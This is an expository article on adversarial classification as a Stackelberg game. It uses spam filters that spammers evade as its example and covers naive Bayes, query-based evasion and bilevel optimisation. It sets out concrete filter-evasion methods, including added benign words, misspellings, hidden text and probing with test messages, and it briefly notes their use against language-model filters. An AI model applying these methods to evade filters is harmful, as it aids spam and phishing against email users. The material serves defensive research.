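# Adversarial classification as a Stackelberg game: learning when spammers adapt to the filter

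## Spam filters, adapting senders and leader-follower games

A classifier is a rule that sorts items into classes. Adversarial classification is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers whose inputs come from people who benefit when the classifier is wrong. The usual example is the spam filter, which sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. Spammers rewrite their messages once the filter starts to block them. Credit card fraud detection has the same structure, since fraudsters choose amounts and shops that will not set off an alert.

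*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) began the work on this problem as a game. It presented a naive Bayes filter (a simple filter based on word frequencies) that computes which disguise would take the spammer the least effort. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) then proposed the Stackelberg prediction game, in which one party publishes a classifier and the other changes its data in response. The game is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market where one firm sets its output first and a rival follows.

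The learner is the party that trains and deploys the classifier, here usually an email provider. The data generator is the party whose data the classifier sorts, and who can change that data. Spam models treat all senders as a single data generator. Brückner's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games* (2012), defends this simplification by arguing that senders do not compete with one another, because each just wants their mail to arrive.

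### How a linear filter works

Software first turns each email into a list of numbers, the feature vector x. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, describe the common "bag of words" method, in which each word or other property of the message has its own entry, recording whether or how often it occurs, and word order is ignored. These vectors are long; the filters that Lowd and Meek trained on Hotmail users' mail in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* had just under 290,000 features, some of them taken from the message headers.

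A linear filter has one weight for every feature. The score of an email is the weighted sum

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ,

and the filter marks the email as spam if the score is positive. One extra feature that always equals 1 lets the designer move the threshold. Suppose "viagra" has weight 3, "offer" has weight 1, "meeting" and "minutes" have −1.5 each, and the constant feature has −1.5. An email with the words "viagra offer" scores 3 + 1 − 1.5 = 2.5, so it goes to the spam folder.

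Nobody sets 290,000 weights by hand. The learner takes n old emails with known labels, yᵢ = +1 for spam and yᵢ = −1 for legitimate mail, and looks for the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖w‖².

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the score moves to the wrong side. Designers use smooth losses, such as the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), because minimising a loss of 1 for each error and 0 otherwise is computationally intractable in general. For the example email, the logistic loss is about 0.08 if the message is spam and about 2.58 if it is legitimate. The factor cᵢ lets some mistakes count for more than others, because a lost business letter hurts a provider's customers far more than one extra advertisement does.

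The last term is the regulariser, a penalty on large weights. Without it, a word that happened to occur only in three old spam messages could receive a very large weight. The constant ρ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the weights towards zero.

The learner minimises the average loss on old mail, but the filter has to work on mail that has not arrived yet. The loss on old mail is a good guide to the loss on future mail if both sets of emails are independent draws from the same probability distribution, an assumption abbreviated to "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Brückner and Scheffer begin by observing that spam breaks this assumption, because senders design their message templates to score low on current filters.

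### What spammers change

A spammer can lower the weighted sum by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. Graham (2003), a programmer who had helped to popularise statistical filters, described these two options in the essay *So Far, So Good*. In the example above, adding "meeting" and "minutes" lowers the score from 2.5 to −0.5, so the email goes through. Replacing "viagra" with "v1agra" has the same effect, because the filter has never seen the new spelling and gives it no weight (1 − 1.5 = −0.5).

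Spammers were using both tricks by 2003. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, a talk given that January, Graham-Cumming (2003), who wrote the free filter POPFile, remarked that spammers seemed to have noticed such programs and started to respond. The early attempts were often poor. Paul Graham's filter put the spam probability of "Viagra" at 0.9848 and that of "V1agra" at 0.9998, because legitimate correspondents never write the second form. The gap was unusually wide because Graham got a lot of legitimate mail about spam. A misspelling helps only the first spammers who use it, and afterwards it is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

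Added innocent words were more dangerous, but only if the spammer chose them with some care. Wittel and Wu appended random words to a very short spam message that two filters both caught. When they added 100 common English words, one of the filters, SpamBayes, passed 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate. When they drew the 100 words from a whole dictionary instead, it passed none, although it labeled most of them unsure. The other filter, CRM114, caught every version.

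Lowd and Meek tested the same attack on a larger scale, training on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages and testing on 10,000 later ones. They rescaled the weights so that adding words whose weights totalled −1 would get half of the currently blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, since so much spam already contained them. Words that are frequent in ordinary English worked, but mostly took a thousand or more. With the right source texts, words frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam took only 112 against a naive Bayes filter and 149 against a maximum entropy filter, another linear filter, trained with the logistic loss. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed only about 30 words. Accuracy on past mail was a poor guide to how well a filter would withstand an attack. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less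 spam than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, but it also had the most negative weights, so a spammer who found its best words could do more with each.

Spammers still use these tricks. Cisco's security research group, Talos, monitored email from March 2024 to July 2025. Its report, *Too salty to handle*, describes phishing emails with invisible characters between the letters of a brand name, and others with whole paragraphs of irrelevant text hidden from the recipient. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (July 2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April that used hidden text. Hidden words such as "puppy", "training" and "notes" diluted suspicious ones such as "rewards", "expires" and "card". Barracuda sells email security and did the count itself, and it counted attempts, so we don't know how many of the emails arrived.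 The method is the same as in 2003, but spammers now also use it against filters built on language models.

### Drift, and change that the filter causes

One response is to retrain the filter often. Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that this worked well, especially when the newest messages were counted several times. But retraining can also make a filter too quick to label mail as spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), a review of attacks that add words to spam, discusses an experiment in which a filter trained on such spam blocked more legitimate mail.

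Retraining also treats changes in spam as ordinary drift. Mail changes for many reasons unrelated to filters, such as new products coming on the market or people writing about a new subject. Under ordinary drift, the distribution of mail, p, depends on the date, and a learner can follow it by collecting fresh examples. In the spam case, p depends on the filter's weights w. Nobody would write "v1agra" if no filter gave weight to "viagra". The learner's actual loss is therefore the expected loss of w on mail from p(w), so w affects both how mail is scored and what mail is sent. As Dalvi and colleagues pointed out, methods for drifting data let the source change over time but leave out this dependence on the classifier.

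An archive of old mail therefore cannot show which of two filters will work better, because it records how senders behaved under the filter in use at the time, and they will behave differently under a new one. To choose well, the learner needs a model of how senders will respond, which game theory provides.

### The word-or-link game

Graham thought links might decide the contest. About 95% of the spam he received contained a web address, which is the hardest part of a spam message to change because the spammer needs the reader to reach a website. Suppose a learner can build a filter that scores either words (W) or links (L), and the spammer can either send plain mail (N) or disguise the words (D). The losses below are invented for illustration, and both players want theirs to be low.

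| | Spammer sends plain mail (N) | Spammer disguises the words (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter scores words (W) | learner 1, spammer 5 | learner 4, spammer 2 |
| Filter scores links (L) | learner 3, spammer 4 | learner 5, spammer 6 |

The word filter is excellent against plain mail but weak against disguised mail. The link filter is mediocre against plain mail, and disguising the words doesn't help the spammer get past it. Because the disguise still takes effort and loses some readers, it raises the spammer's cost from 4 to 6.

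A player's best response is the action with the lowest cost to that player, given the other player's action. The learner's best response is W, the word filter, whether the spammer plays N (1 rather than 3) or D (4 rather than 5). W therefore strictly dominates L, which means that it gives the learner a lower cost whatever the spammer does. The spammer's best response depends on the filter. It is D against W (2 rather than 5) and N against L (4 rather than 6).

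If the two players choose without seeing each other's choice, the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions where neither player gains by switching alone. This game has exactly one, in which the learner picks W, the spammer picks D, and the learner's loss is 4.

A cautious learner might ignore the spammer's losses and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. That loss is 4 under W and 5 under L, so this rule also picks W. The rule is right for a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain and the spammer wants whatever hurts the learner most. But the game in the table is not zero-sum. Both players do badly at LD, and a spammer who answered L with D would lose 6 instead of 4 just to hurt the learner. Brückner and Scheffer object to worst-case models of spam because a fraudster wants profit, which conflicts with the provider's aims but is not their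 exact opposite.

In the Stackelberg version of the game, the learner moves first and the spammer sees its choice. If the learner commits to W, the spammer disguises the words and the learner's cost is 4, as before. If the learner commits to L, the spammer sends plain mail and the learner's cost is 3. The Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will best-respond, and that response. Here the learner commits to L and the spammer responds with N. If θ₁ is the leader's cost and θ₂ the follower's, the leader chooses a₁ to minimise θ₁(a₁, a₂) subject to the condition that a₂ minimises θ₂(a₁, ·). One solves the game backwards, first finding the follower's reply to each possible commitment and then choosing the commitment that gives the leader the lowest cost.

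A leader can gain by committing to a dominated action because dominance compares the leader's actions with the spammer's action held fixed, while the leader's choice changes what the spammer does. The effect is well known outside machine learning. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) opens with a two-by-two game of the same kind, and stresses that the leader must be unable to backtrack and that the follower must see the commitment. Both conditions matter for the filter. Once plain mail is arriving, the learner could reduce its loss to 1 by switching to W, but a spammer who expects the switch will disguise the words from the start, and the learner's loss will be 4 again.

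Moving first can be a disadvantage. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so a leader who has to show a coin first loses. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) uses this game to show that a leader restricted to definite actions can be worse off than in the Nash equilibrium, where both players toss their coins at random. The leader can avoid this problem by committing to a lottery over actions, which would also help the email provider. If the learner uses W for a share q of the mail, the spammer's cost is 4 + q for plain mail and 6 − 4q for disguised mail. Plain mail stays cheaper as long as q is below 0.4, so the learner can reduce its own cost, 3 − 2q, almost to 2.2. This works only if the spammer knows the share but cannot tell which filter a given message will meet.

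### What to ask of a model

The numbers in the table are made up, so the result is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Any model of this type makes assumptions about who moves first, what each side knows, and how much a sender loses by manipulating its messages.

The order of moves depends on how a filter is used. Brückner gives the example of a security company that releases a filter at regular intervals for customers' own computers. Spammers have time to study each release before the next one, so the learner leads. A provider that checks its customers' outgoing mail blocks a spammer's account before the spammer can adjust, so simultaneous choice describes this case better. The data generator can also move first, in which case the learner sees the new, still unlabelled mail before choosing a filter.

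A Stackelberg model usually assumes that the follower can see the whole classifier, but few providers publish theirs. Cisco Talos assumes that attackers can only guess which features a defence uses. Lowd and Meek's figures give a rough idea of how much more a spammer can do with better knowledge. A spammer who guesses has to add well over a hundred words, while one who can test the filter needs about 30. For the learner, committing to L is a good choice only if it is right about the spammer's costs. The Nash solution is no safer in this respect. Brückner and Scheffer warn that a learner who plays it may do arbitrarily badly if the adversary does not, or if there are several equilibria and the two sides aim at different ones.

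A change in manipulation cost alone can reverse which filter the learner should commit to. If the spammer's cost at LD falls from 6 to 3, disguised mail becomes the best response to either filter. Committing to L then gives the learner a loss of 5, which makes the word filter the better commitment. In practice, manipulation cost includes effort, money and the sales lost when a message no longer reads like an offer, and it changes over time. In 2003, Graham was reassured that spammers' software could misspell words but could not rewrite a pitch in less suspicious language, which "would take AI". Barracuda reports that attackers now use AI to write endless normal-sounding filler for free, with different text in every email.

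## A naive Bayes filter that computes the spammer's cheapest disguise

The filter of Dalvi and colleagues starts as a naive Bayes filter trained on old mail. For each new message, it works out which spam messages a sender could have disguised as this text, and adjusts the spam score accordingly. This calculation requires the spammer's gain from a delivered message and the cost of each change.

### Payoffs and moves

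Both players in the model try to maximize a payoff. The label + means spam, − means legitimate mail, and U_C(a, b) is the learner's payoff for labelling a message a when its true class is b. In the experiments, the payoff was 1 for a correct label, −1 for a missed spam, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the run. Measuring feature i may also reduce the learner's payoff by V_i. This reduction can be large in counter-terrorism, where a measurement may take staff and equipment, but it is close to zero for email.

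The spammer receives U_A(−, +) = 20 for each spam message that gets through and nothing otherwise. Changing message x into x′ costs W(x, x′), the sum of the costs of the individual changes. If C is the filter and A is the spammer's rule for rewriting messages, the expected payoffs are

learner: Σ P(x, y) [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ V_i]

spammer: Σ P(x, y) [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))],

where the outer sums run over all messages x and classes y. Legitimate senders change nothing, so A(x) = x for their mail. The game is not zero-sum, since a false alarm hurts the learner and does nothing for the spammer.

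Dalvi and colleagues would have preferred to compute a Nash equilibrium. They proved that one exists if each possible change either costs one unit or is impossible, but computing it requires the exact probability of every possible message. In general, there are too many options for this to be practical. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and a filter can label each of them either way, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible filters.

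They settled for a sequence of three moves. The learner trains a plain naive Bayes filter on undisguised mail, the spammer computes the best disguises against that filter, and the learner computes the best filter against those disguises. Each side knows the other's payoffs and costs. The spammer also knows every probability in the plain filter, but assumes the learner expects no disguises.

### The gap and the cheapest way to close it

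Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and multiplies the resulting probabilities as if words occurred independently of one another within each class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-odds that the message is spam:

LO(x) = ln [P(+)/P(−)] + Σ ln [P(x_i|+)/P(x_i|−)].

This is a linear filter like the one described earlier, except that the weights come from counting and not from minimising a loss.

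The learner should block a message when blocking has the higher expected payoff. That is the case when the odds of spam exceed

[U_C(−, −) − U_C(+, −)] / [U_C(+, +) − U_C(−, +)].

With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the threshold is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, so the filter blocks a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is 500.5. A message's gap is its log-odds minus the logarithm of the threshold. The plain filter blocks every message with a positive gap, and the spammer has to lower the message's log-odds by the size of the gap to get it through.

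Suppose that change i closes Δ_i of the gap and costs W_i. Let δ_i be 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 otherwise. The spammer's problem is then to

minimise Σ W_i δ_i subject to Σ Δ_i δ_i ≥ gap(x).

Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum-cost camouflage of x. The spammer uses it if it costs less than 20, the value of delivery, and otherwise sends the message unchanged. Finding it is a variant of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. The spammer instead has to reach a required total at the lowest cost. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

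Rounding makes it manageable. If all log-odds are whole multiples of a small step, the learner can use dynamic programming, which builds the answer up from smaller problems. Let F(i, g) be the lowest cost of closing a gap of g steps with the first i changes only. The spammer either leaves out change i or makes it, so

F(i, g) = min { F(i − 1, g), W_i + F(i − 1, g − Δ_i) },

with F = 0 once nothing is left to close, and F infinite if some gap remains and there are no more changes to try. The running time grows with the size of the gap in steps times the number of possible feature values. A finer step gives a more exact answer and takes longer.

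For example, a message might have a gap of 3.0 and three available words that would close 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 of it, each at a cost of 1. In steps of 0.5, the gap is 6 and the words close 4, 3 and 1. The first word alone cannot close 6 steps. With the second word as well, F(2, 6) = 1 + F(1, 3) = 2. The third word does not help, since F(3, 6) is the smaller of F(2, 6) = 2 and 1 + F(2, 5) = 3. So the spammer adds the first two words, which lowers the gap to −0.5 at a total cost of 2, for a delivery worth 20.

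When all words cost the same, the spammer could get this answer by adding the strongest words first. That shortcut fails when costs differ. Suppose a fourth word closes 3.0 and costs 1.8. A spammer who goes by the gap closed per unit of cost starts with the 2.0 word, still needs another, takes the new one next and pays 2.8 in total, although the new word alone would have been enough. Hence the dynamic program, which Dalvi and colleagues needed when they made the price of a word depend on its length. (Later filters put a search over binary features into the training itself.)

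### Scoring a message as a possible disguise

The disguises change only one of the probabilities that the learner uses, the probability of seeing message x′ given that it is spam. The new value is

P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), summed over all x with A(x) = x′.

The learner adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′. The sum includes x′ itself only if the spammer would have left it unchanged, either because the plain filter already passes it or because no disguise is worth making.

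In the example, x′ is the message with the two added words. Suppose that each of these words occurs in a tenth of undisguised spam, so spam without a given word is nine times as common as the same spam with it. The version with only the 1.5 word has a gap of 1.5, and its cheapest disguise is to add the 2.0 word. The version with only the 2.0 word has a gap of 1.0, and its cheapest disguise is to add the 1.5 word. Both therefore become x′, as does the original with neither word. Counting spam that already contained both words, x′ has four sources, with relative weights 1, 9, 9 and 81. The probability that a spam message arrives as x′ is therefore 100 times the plain filter's estimate. The log-odds of spam rise by ln 100 ≈ 4.6, the gap goes from −0.5 to 4.1, and the adversary-aware filter blocks the message.

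A real message has far too many possible sources to list. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the cheapest disguise of some message, it is also the cheapest disguise of the same message with some of the changes already made. The learner can therefore undo one change at a time to see which words could have been part of a disguise. In their experiments, counting only the sources a single change away was enough. In the example, that would give 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 and a gap of 2.4, so the filter would still block the message. For added words, both the spammer's and the learner's calculations took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

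More strangely, the formula makes the aware filter accept as legitimate some messages that the plain filter blocks. If disguising such a message was worthwhile, the spammer would have done it, so under the model's assumptions no spam arrives in that form and P_A(x′|+) is zero.

### The Ling-Spam test

The main test used Ling-Spam, an archive of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. A simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to a message, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. Each cell below gives the number of spam messages missed, then the number of legitimate messages blocked.

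| Filter and test mail | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, untouched mail | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Plain, words added | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Aware, words added | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Plain, synonyms swapped | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Aware, synonyms swapped | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

When the spammer added words, the plain filter missed all the spam. At a penalty of 10, its average payoff works out to 0.660 per message, slightly less than the 0.667 a provider would get with no filter. The aware filter missed 93 spam messages, one fewer than the plain filter missed on unaltered mail, and its average payoff was 0.936. Synonyms gave the spammer fewer ways to disguise spam, and the plain filter still caught 73 messages. But the aware filter recovered less of the loss than it did against added words, missing 164.

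A spammer needs fewer than twenty added words to beat a plain filter. In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) let the spammer add at most two words, and naive Bayes again missed every spam message in Ling-Spam.

False alarms drop because of the odd rule about messages that the plain filter blocks. When a linguist's email looks like spam, the aware filter passes it, because a spammer would have disguised it better. Naveiro and colleagues saw the same effect in a related filter, which was more accurate on attacked mail than plain naive Bayes was on untouched mail, and they explain it the same way.

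The figure of 93 comes from a test in which the simulated spammer followed exactly the rule that the learner had built into the filter, with the same costs and the same payoff of 20. The test shows that the computation works and that the approximations do little harm, but it is weak evidence of how the filter would do against spammers who behave differently.

### The spammer answers the old filter

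The spammer in this model responds to the plain filter, which the learner has already replaced by the time the mail arrives. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) point to this simplification in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*. The learner in effect moves last. It sees or can compute the disguises and picks the best reply, and the spammer cannot react.

If the spammer did react to the aware filter, the best response would be to send the original spam unchanged, because the filter passes every message that the spammer would have found worth disguising. In the example, the message with a gap of 3.0 now gets through as written.

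If the learner closed this hole by blocking whatever either filter blocks, the spammer could still get through by adding a few more words than necessary. A cheapest disguise contains no superfluous words, so the aware filter does not treat a message as disguised if it would still pass the plain filter after losing any one of its words. Suppose the spammer adds all three words from the example and a fourth that reduces the gap by 1.5. The gap falls to −2.5, and would still be −0.5 without the strongest word. No spam has this message as its cheapest disguise, so the aware filter leaves its score unchanged and the message passes both filters, at a cost of 4. Spammers who hide whole paragraphs of irrelevant text in their emails already add more than the minimum.

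A learner that only replies also cannot gain from commitment. In the word-or-link game, it would keep using the word filter, even though committing to the link filter would lower its loss.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also had the learner move second, and made this order explicit by modelling a Stackelberg game in which the adversary leads. Their example is a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails. The malware's author cuts the number of emails to the most profitable level, and the learner then sets the threshold. The two can reach a point where sending more would expose the machine, sending fewer would earn less, and a lower threshold would flag too many innocent computers. The learner can use this end state to judge whether a feature is worth its cost in the long run. Brückner and Scheffer object that this order requires the adversary to reveal how the data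 will change before the learner chooses, which leaves the learner with an ordinary training problem on the changed data. A provider releasing a filter doesn't know in advance how the data will change.

### A repeated game that never settles

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, again on the Ling-Spam dataset with a spammer who adds words. In each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes filter on the decisions of the learner's latest filter and computes the cheapest disguises against this copy. The learner then builds a new aware filter from the same copy and applies it to the disguised mail. The spammer never models the aware filter directly, but the copies performed about as well as the filters they imitated.

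The aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, by the widest margin at a penalty of 1,000. But the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the learner's payoff alternated between two values.

Retraining can cycle because the spammer keeps changing which words it adds. Suppose "syntax" and "phoneme" are the strongest signs of legitimate mail in one round. The spammer adds them to a lot of spam, so the next filter no longer treats them as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammer switches to other words. Once "syntax" and "phoneme" disappear from spam, a later filter treats them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer returns to them. Matching pennies cycles in the same way if each player always responds to the other's last coin. Later work has established conditions under which repeated retraining converges.

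In Lowd and Meek's tests on Hotmail messages, a spammer with a good word list got 63% to 87% of previously blocked spam past naive Bayes, and nearly all of it past a maximum entropy filter. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the spammer in that test kept using the old list, so the experiment doesn't show how well retraining works when the spammer responds with new words. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

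### What a spammer can learn by sending test messages

Dalvi and colleagues admitted that the two sides are unlikely to know each other's parameters, and expected rough guesses to be possible. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic, and asked how much a spammer could find out by experiment. Their spammer has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The spammer can send any further message to a test account and see whether it arrives. The aim is to find a version that gets through at close to the lowest possible cost, using a number of test messages that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The cost of a version x is

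a(x) = Σ a_i |x_i − x_i*|,

where x* is the message that the spammer would most like to send and a_i is the price of changing feature i by one unit.

If features can take any numerical value, linear filters are easy to beat. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and a spam message and changes one into the other, feature by feature, until the filter's classification changes. This gives two messages on either side of the boundary. From there, the spammer varies each feature in turn to see how far it must move before the classification changes, which reveals the feature's relative weight. The spammer then needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, because changing any other would cost more for the same reduction in the spam score. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε above zero.

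Words are harder, since a word is either in the message or not and the spammer can use it only once. Even determining whether a given word can ever change the message's classification is NP-hard. But the spammer does not need to know all the weights. If all changes count equally, a simple procedure finds a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer starts with a version that gets through the filter, removes every unnecessary change, and then tries to replace any two changes with a single new one.

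With the same gap of 3.0, the spammer's first successful version might contain the 1.5 word and three weak words that close 0.5 each. It costs 4, and the filter would block it if any of these words were missing. The spammer replaces two weak words with the 2.0 word, and the message still arrives. The last weak word is now unnecessary, so the spammer removes it and reaches the cheapest disguise, at a cost of 2, without seeing the filter's weights.

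On the Hotmail filters, the procedure did better than the theory guarantees. Lowd and Meek limited the spammer to 23,000 dictionary words, or to lists of 1,000. The median disguise changed 10 to 17% more words than the minimum, depending on the filter and the list, and the worst changed 50% more. Against naive Bayes with the full dictionary, the median run took 261,000 test messages and ended with 23 changed words. With the 1,000 most common words, it took 25,000 messages and ended with 34 changed words. The procedure failed to start in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against the maximum entropy filter, because no change to the words in the body of the email changed the filter's classification.

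Whether that many test messages are worth sending depends on the target. In their other paper, Lowd and Meek reckon that sending 100,000 is reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A spammer can also settle for a less efficient list. It took 62,000 test messages to find the lists that cut the attack on naive Bayes to about 30 words, but only about 3,000 to find a list from which a typical spam needs 59 words. Random errors in the filter's answers would not stop such a spammer, who could repeat each test and average the results.

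These results make the near-optimal spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model more plausible, because a yes or no from a test account can stand in for most of the missing knowledge. But test messages also strengthen Lowd and Meek's objection that this spammer knows nothing of the learner's adjustments. Anyone who sent the original spam to a test account would discover at once that the aware filter lets it through.

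Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the analysis beyond linear filters in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*. Their methods work whenever the blocked messages or the passed messages form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For linear filters, the methods need fewer test messages than Lowd and Meek's because they search directly for a disguise that changes the message little and leave most of the boundary unexplored. The methods assume the filter stays the same during the search, as it would between two releases of a filter that runs on customers' own computers.

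## The Stackelberg prediction game of Brückner and Scheffer

In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer responds to a filter that the learner has already replaced. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, the spammer responds to the new filter, and the learner predicts that response when choosing the filter's weights. This is much harder to calculate, so they simplified how the spammer disguises a message. They represent each message as a point in space, which its sender can move in any direction and by any amount.

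### The two cost functions

The learner wants a low loss on mail that nobody has written yet. Brückner and Scheffer use the n old messages x₁, …, xₙ as stand-ins. For each one, let zᵢ be the version that its sender would have written in response to the filter w. The label yᵢ stays the same, because rewording a spam message does not make anyone want it. The players' costs are

learner: θ₁(w, z) = Σ bᵢ L(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

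data generator: θ₂(w, z) = Σ cᵢ ℓ(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2n) Σ ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖².

L is the learner's loss and ℓ is the data generator's. The weights bᵢ and cᵢ are positive, each set sums to 1, and they let some messages matter more than others to either side. The regularisation constant is λ for the learner and, from here on, ρ for the data generator. Both losses depend on a message's score, not just on whether it arrives.

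The last term is the manipulation cost. It is half the squared distance between the old and new versions of a message, averaged over all messages and multiplied by ρ. If ρ is large, senders barely change their mail. Because the distance is squared, a small change adds very little to this term, and doubling a change quadruples the amount it adds.

Brückner treats each round of the contest as a separate game. A spammer typically rents a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to send a batch of mail and wants that batch to make money. A provider cannot accept a bad filter now to get a better one later. Within a round, the learner moves first and knows both cost functions. The data generator then sees the filter and picks the z that minimizes θ₂.

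Sometimes several responses are equally good for the data generator but not for the learner. Brückner and Scheffer have the learner assume the worst of them. If R(w) is the set of best responses to w, the learner solves

min over w of max over z in R(w) of θ₁(w, z).

This rule can affect which filter the learner picks. Suppose that in the word-or-link game, the spammer's loss from sending disguised mail against the link filter is 4 instead of 6. The spammer now loses the same amount with plain or disguised mail, but the learner loses 3 in one case and 5 in the other. An optimistic learner expects to lose 3 and commits to the link filter, while a pessimistic learner expects to lose 5 and keeps the word filter, with its loss of 4. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, also choose pessimism,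 because someone trying to get past a filter is unlikely to break ties in the learner's favour.

The pessimistic learner still expects less harm than one who plays a zero-sum game because, as Brückner points out, the pessimistic learner considers only the data generator's best responses rather than everything the data generator could do.

### Why bilevel problems are hard

The learner's task is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one minimisation problem has another as a constraint. The learner has to solve the data generator's problem for each filter it evaluates. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even if all objectives and constraints are linear.

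Most of the difficulty comes from limits on what the follower can do. Suppose a spammer can add exactly one word to a message, either "meeting", with a weight of −1.5, or "minutes", with a weight of −1.4. The spammer adds "meeting" because it lowers the score more. If the learner moves the weight of "meeting" towards zero, the score of the disguised message rises until the weight reaches −1.4. Beyond that point the spammer switches to "minutes", and raising the weight of "meeting" further doesn't change the score. The learner's objective function therefore has a kink at −1.4. With thousands of words and messages there are many such kinks, and ordinary training methods, which follow the slope of the function downhill, do not work well.

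A common approach is to replace the follower's problem with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations and inequalities that normally hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. The resulting methods only handle small problems and may not converge even to a local optimum, so Brückner and Scheffer found them unsuitable for spam filtering and removed the follower's constraints instead.

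### Deriving the spammer's response

Once the weights w are fixed, the data generator's cost splits into separate parts, one for each message. The data generator can therefore choose each zᵢ on its own, by minimising

cᵢ ℓ(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2n)‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖².

Suppose that ℓ is smooth and convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as the score rises. The squared distance curves upwards in every direction, so the sum has exactly one minimum. If there are no limits on zᵢ, the gradient at that minimum is zero:

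cᵢ ℓ′(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) w + (ρ/n)(zᵢ − xᵢ) = 0.

Here ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the score. Rearranging gives

zᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, where τᵢ = −(n/ρ) cᵢ ℓ′(w·zᵢ, yᵢ).

The sender moves the message along the weight vector w, because moving it at right angles to w would take effort without changing the score. If the sender wants a low score, ℓ′ is positive and τᵢ is negative. The message then loses a bit of every word with a positive weight and gains a bit of every word with a negative weight.

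The formula for τᵢ still contains the unknown zᵢ, but only through its score. That score is w·zᵢ = w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², because w·w = ‖w‖². Hence

τᵢ = −(n/ρ) cᵢ ℓ′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ).

This is one equation in one unknown, however many features a message has. It has only one solution because the left side increases with τᵢ and the right side does not.

The learner can now put the new scores into its own cost function. The bilevel problem becomes an ordinary constrained problem:

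minimise Σ bᵢ L(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖² over w and τ₁, …, τₙ,

subject to the equation for τᵢ for every message i.

Theorem 1 of Brückner and Scheffer states that a solution to this problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium. With 400 messages and 290,000 features, the data generator's response consists of 116 million numbers, which the theorem replaces with 400.

The pessimistic rule for ties is no longer needed. Many emails can have the same feature vector, for instance because a bag of words ignores word order, and they are all equally good for the sender. But the filter also gives them the same score, so the learner's loss is the same whichever one the sender chooses.

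The theorem requires the data generator's loss to be convex and continuously differentiable, and the feature space to be unrestricted, so that every point in it corresponds to some possible message. Brückner and Scheffer introduce the result as a special case of the bilevel problem. In the thesis, Brückner calls it a relaxed version, which is more accurate for email, since many points in the feature space do not correspond to any email.

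Solving the new problem also doesn't guarantee finding the equilibrium. The objective and the constraints are not jointly convex in w and τ, so there can be several local minima, some worse than others. The standard method is sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly solves simpler quadratic versions of the problem. If the losses are smooth enough, it finds a point that satisfies the KKT conditions. The best filter satisfies these conditions, but a worse one can too. Solvers can find the global optimum if both players use squared losses, as in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026).

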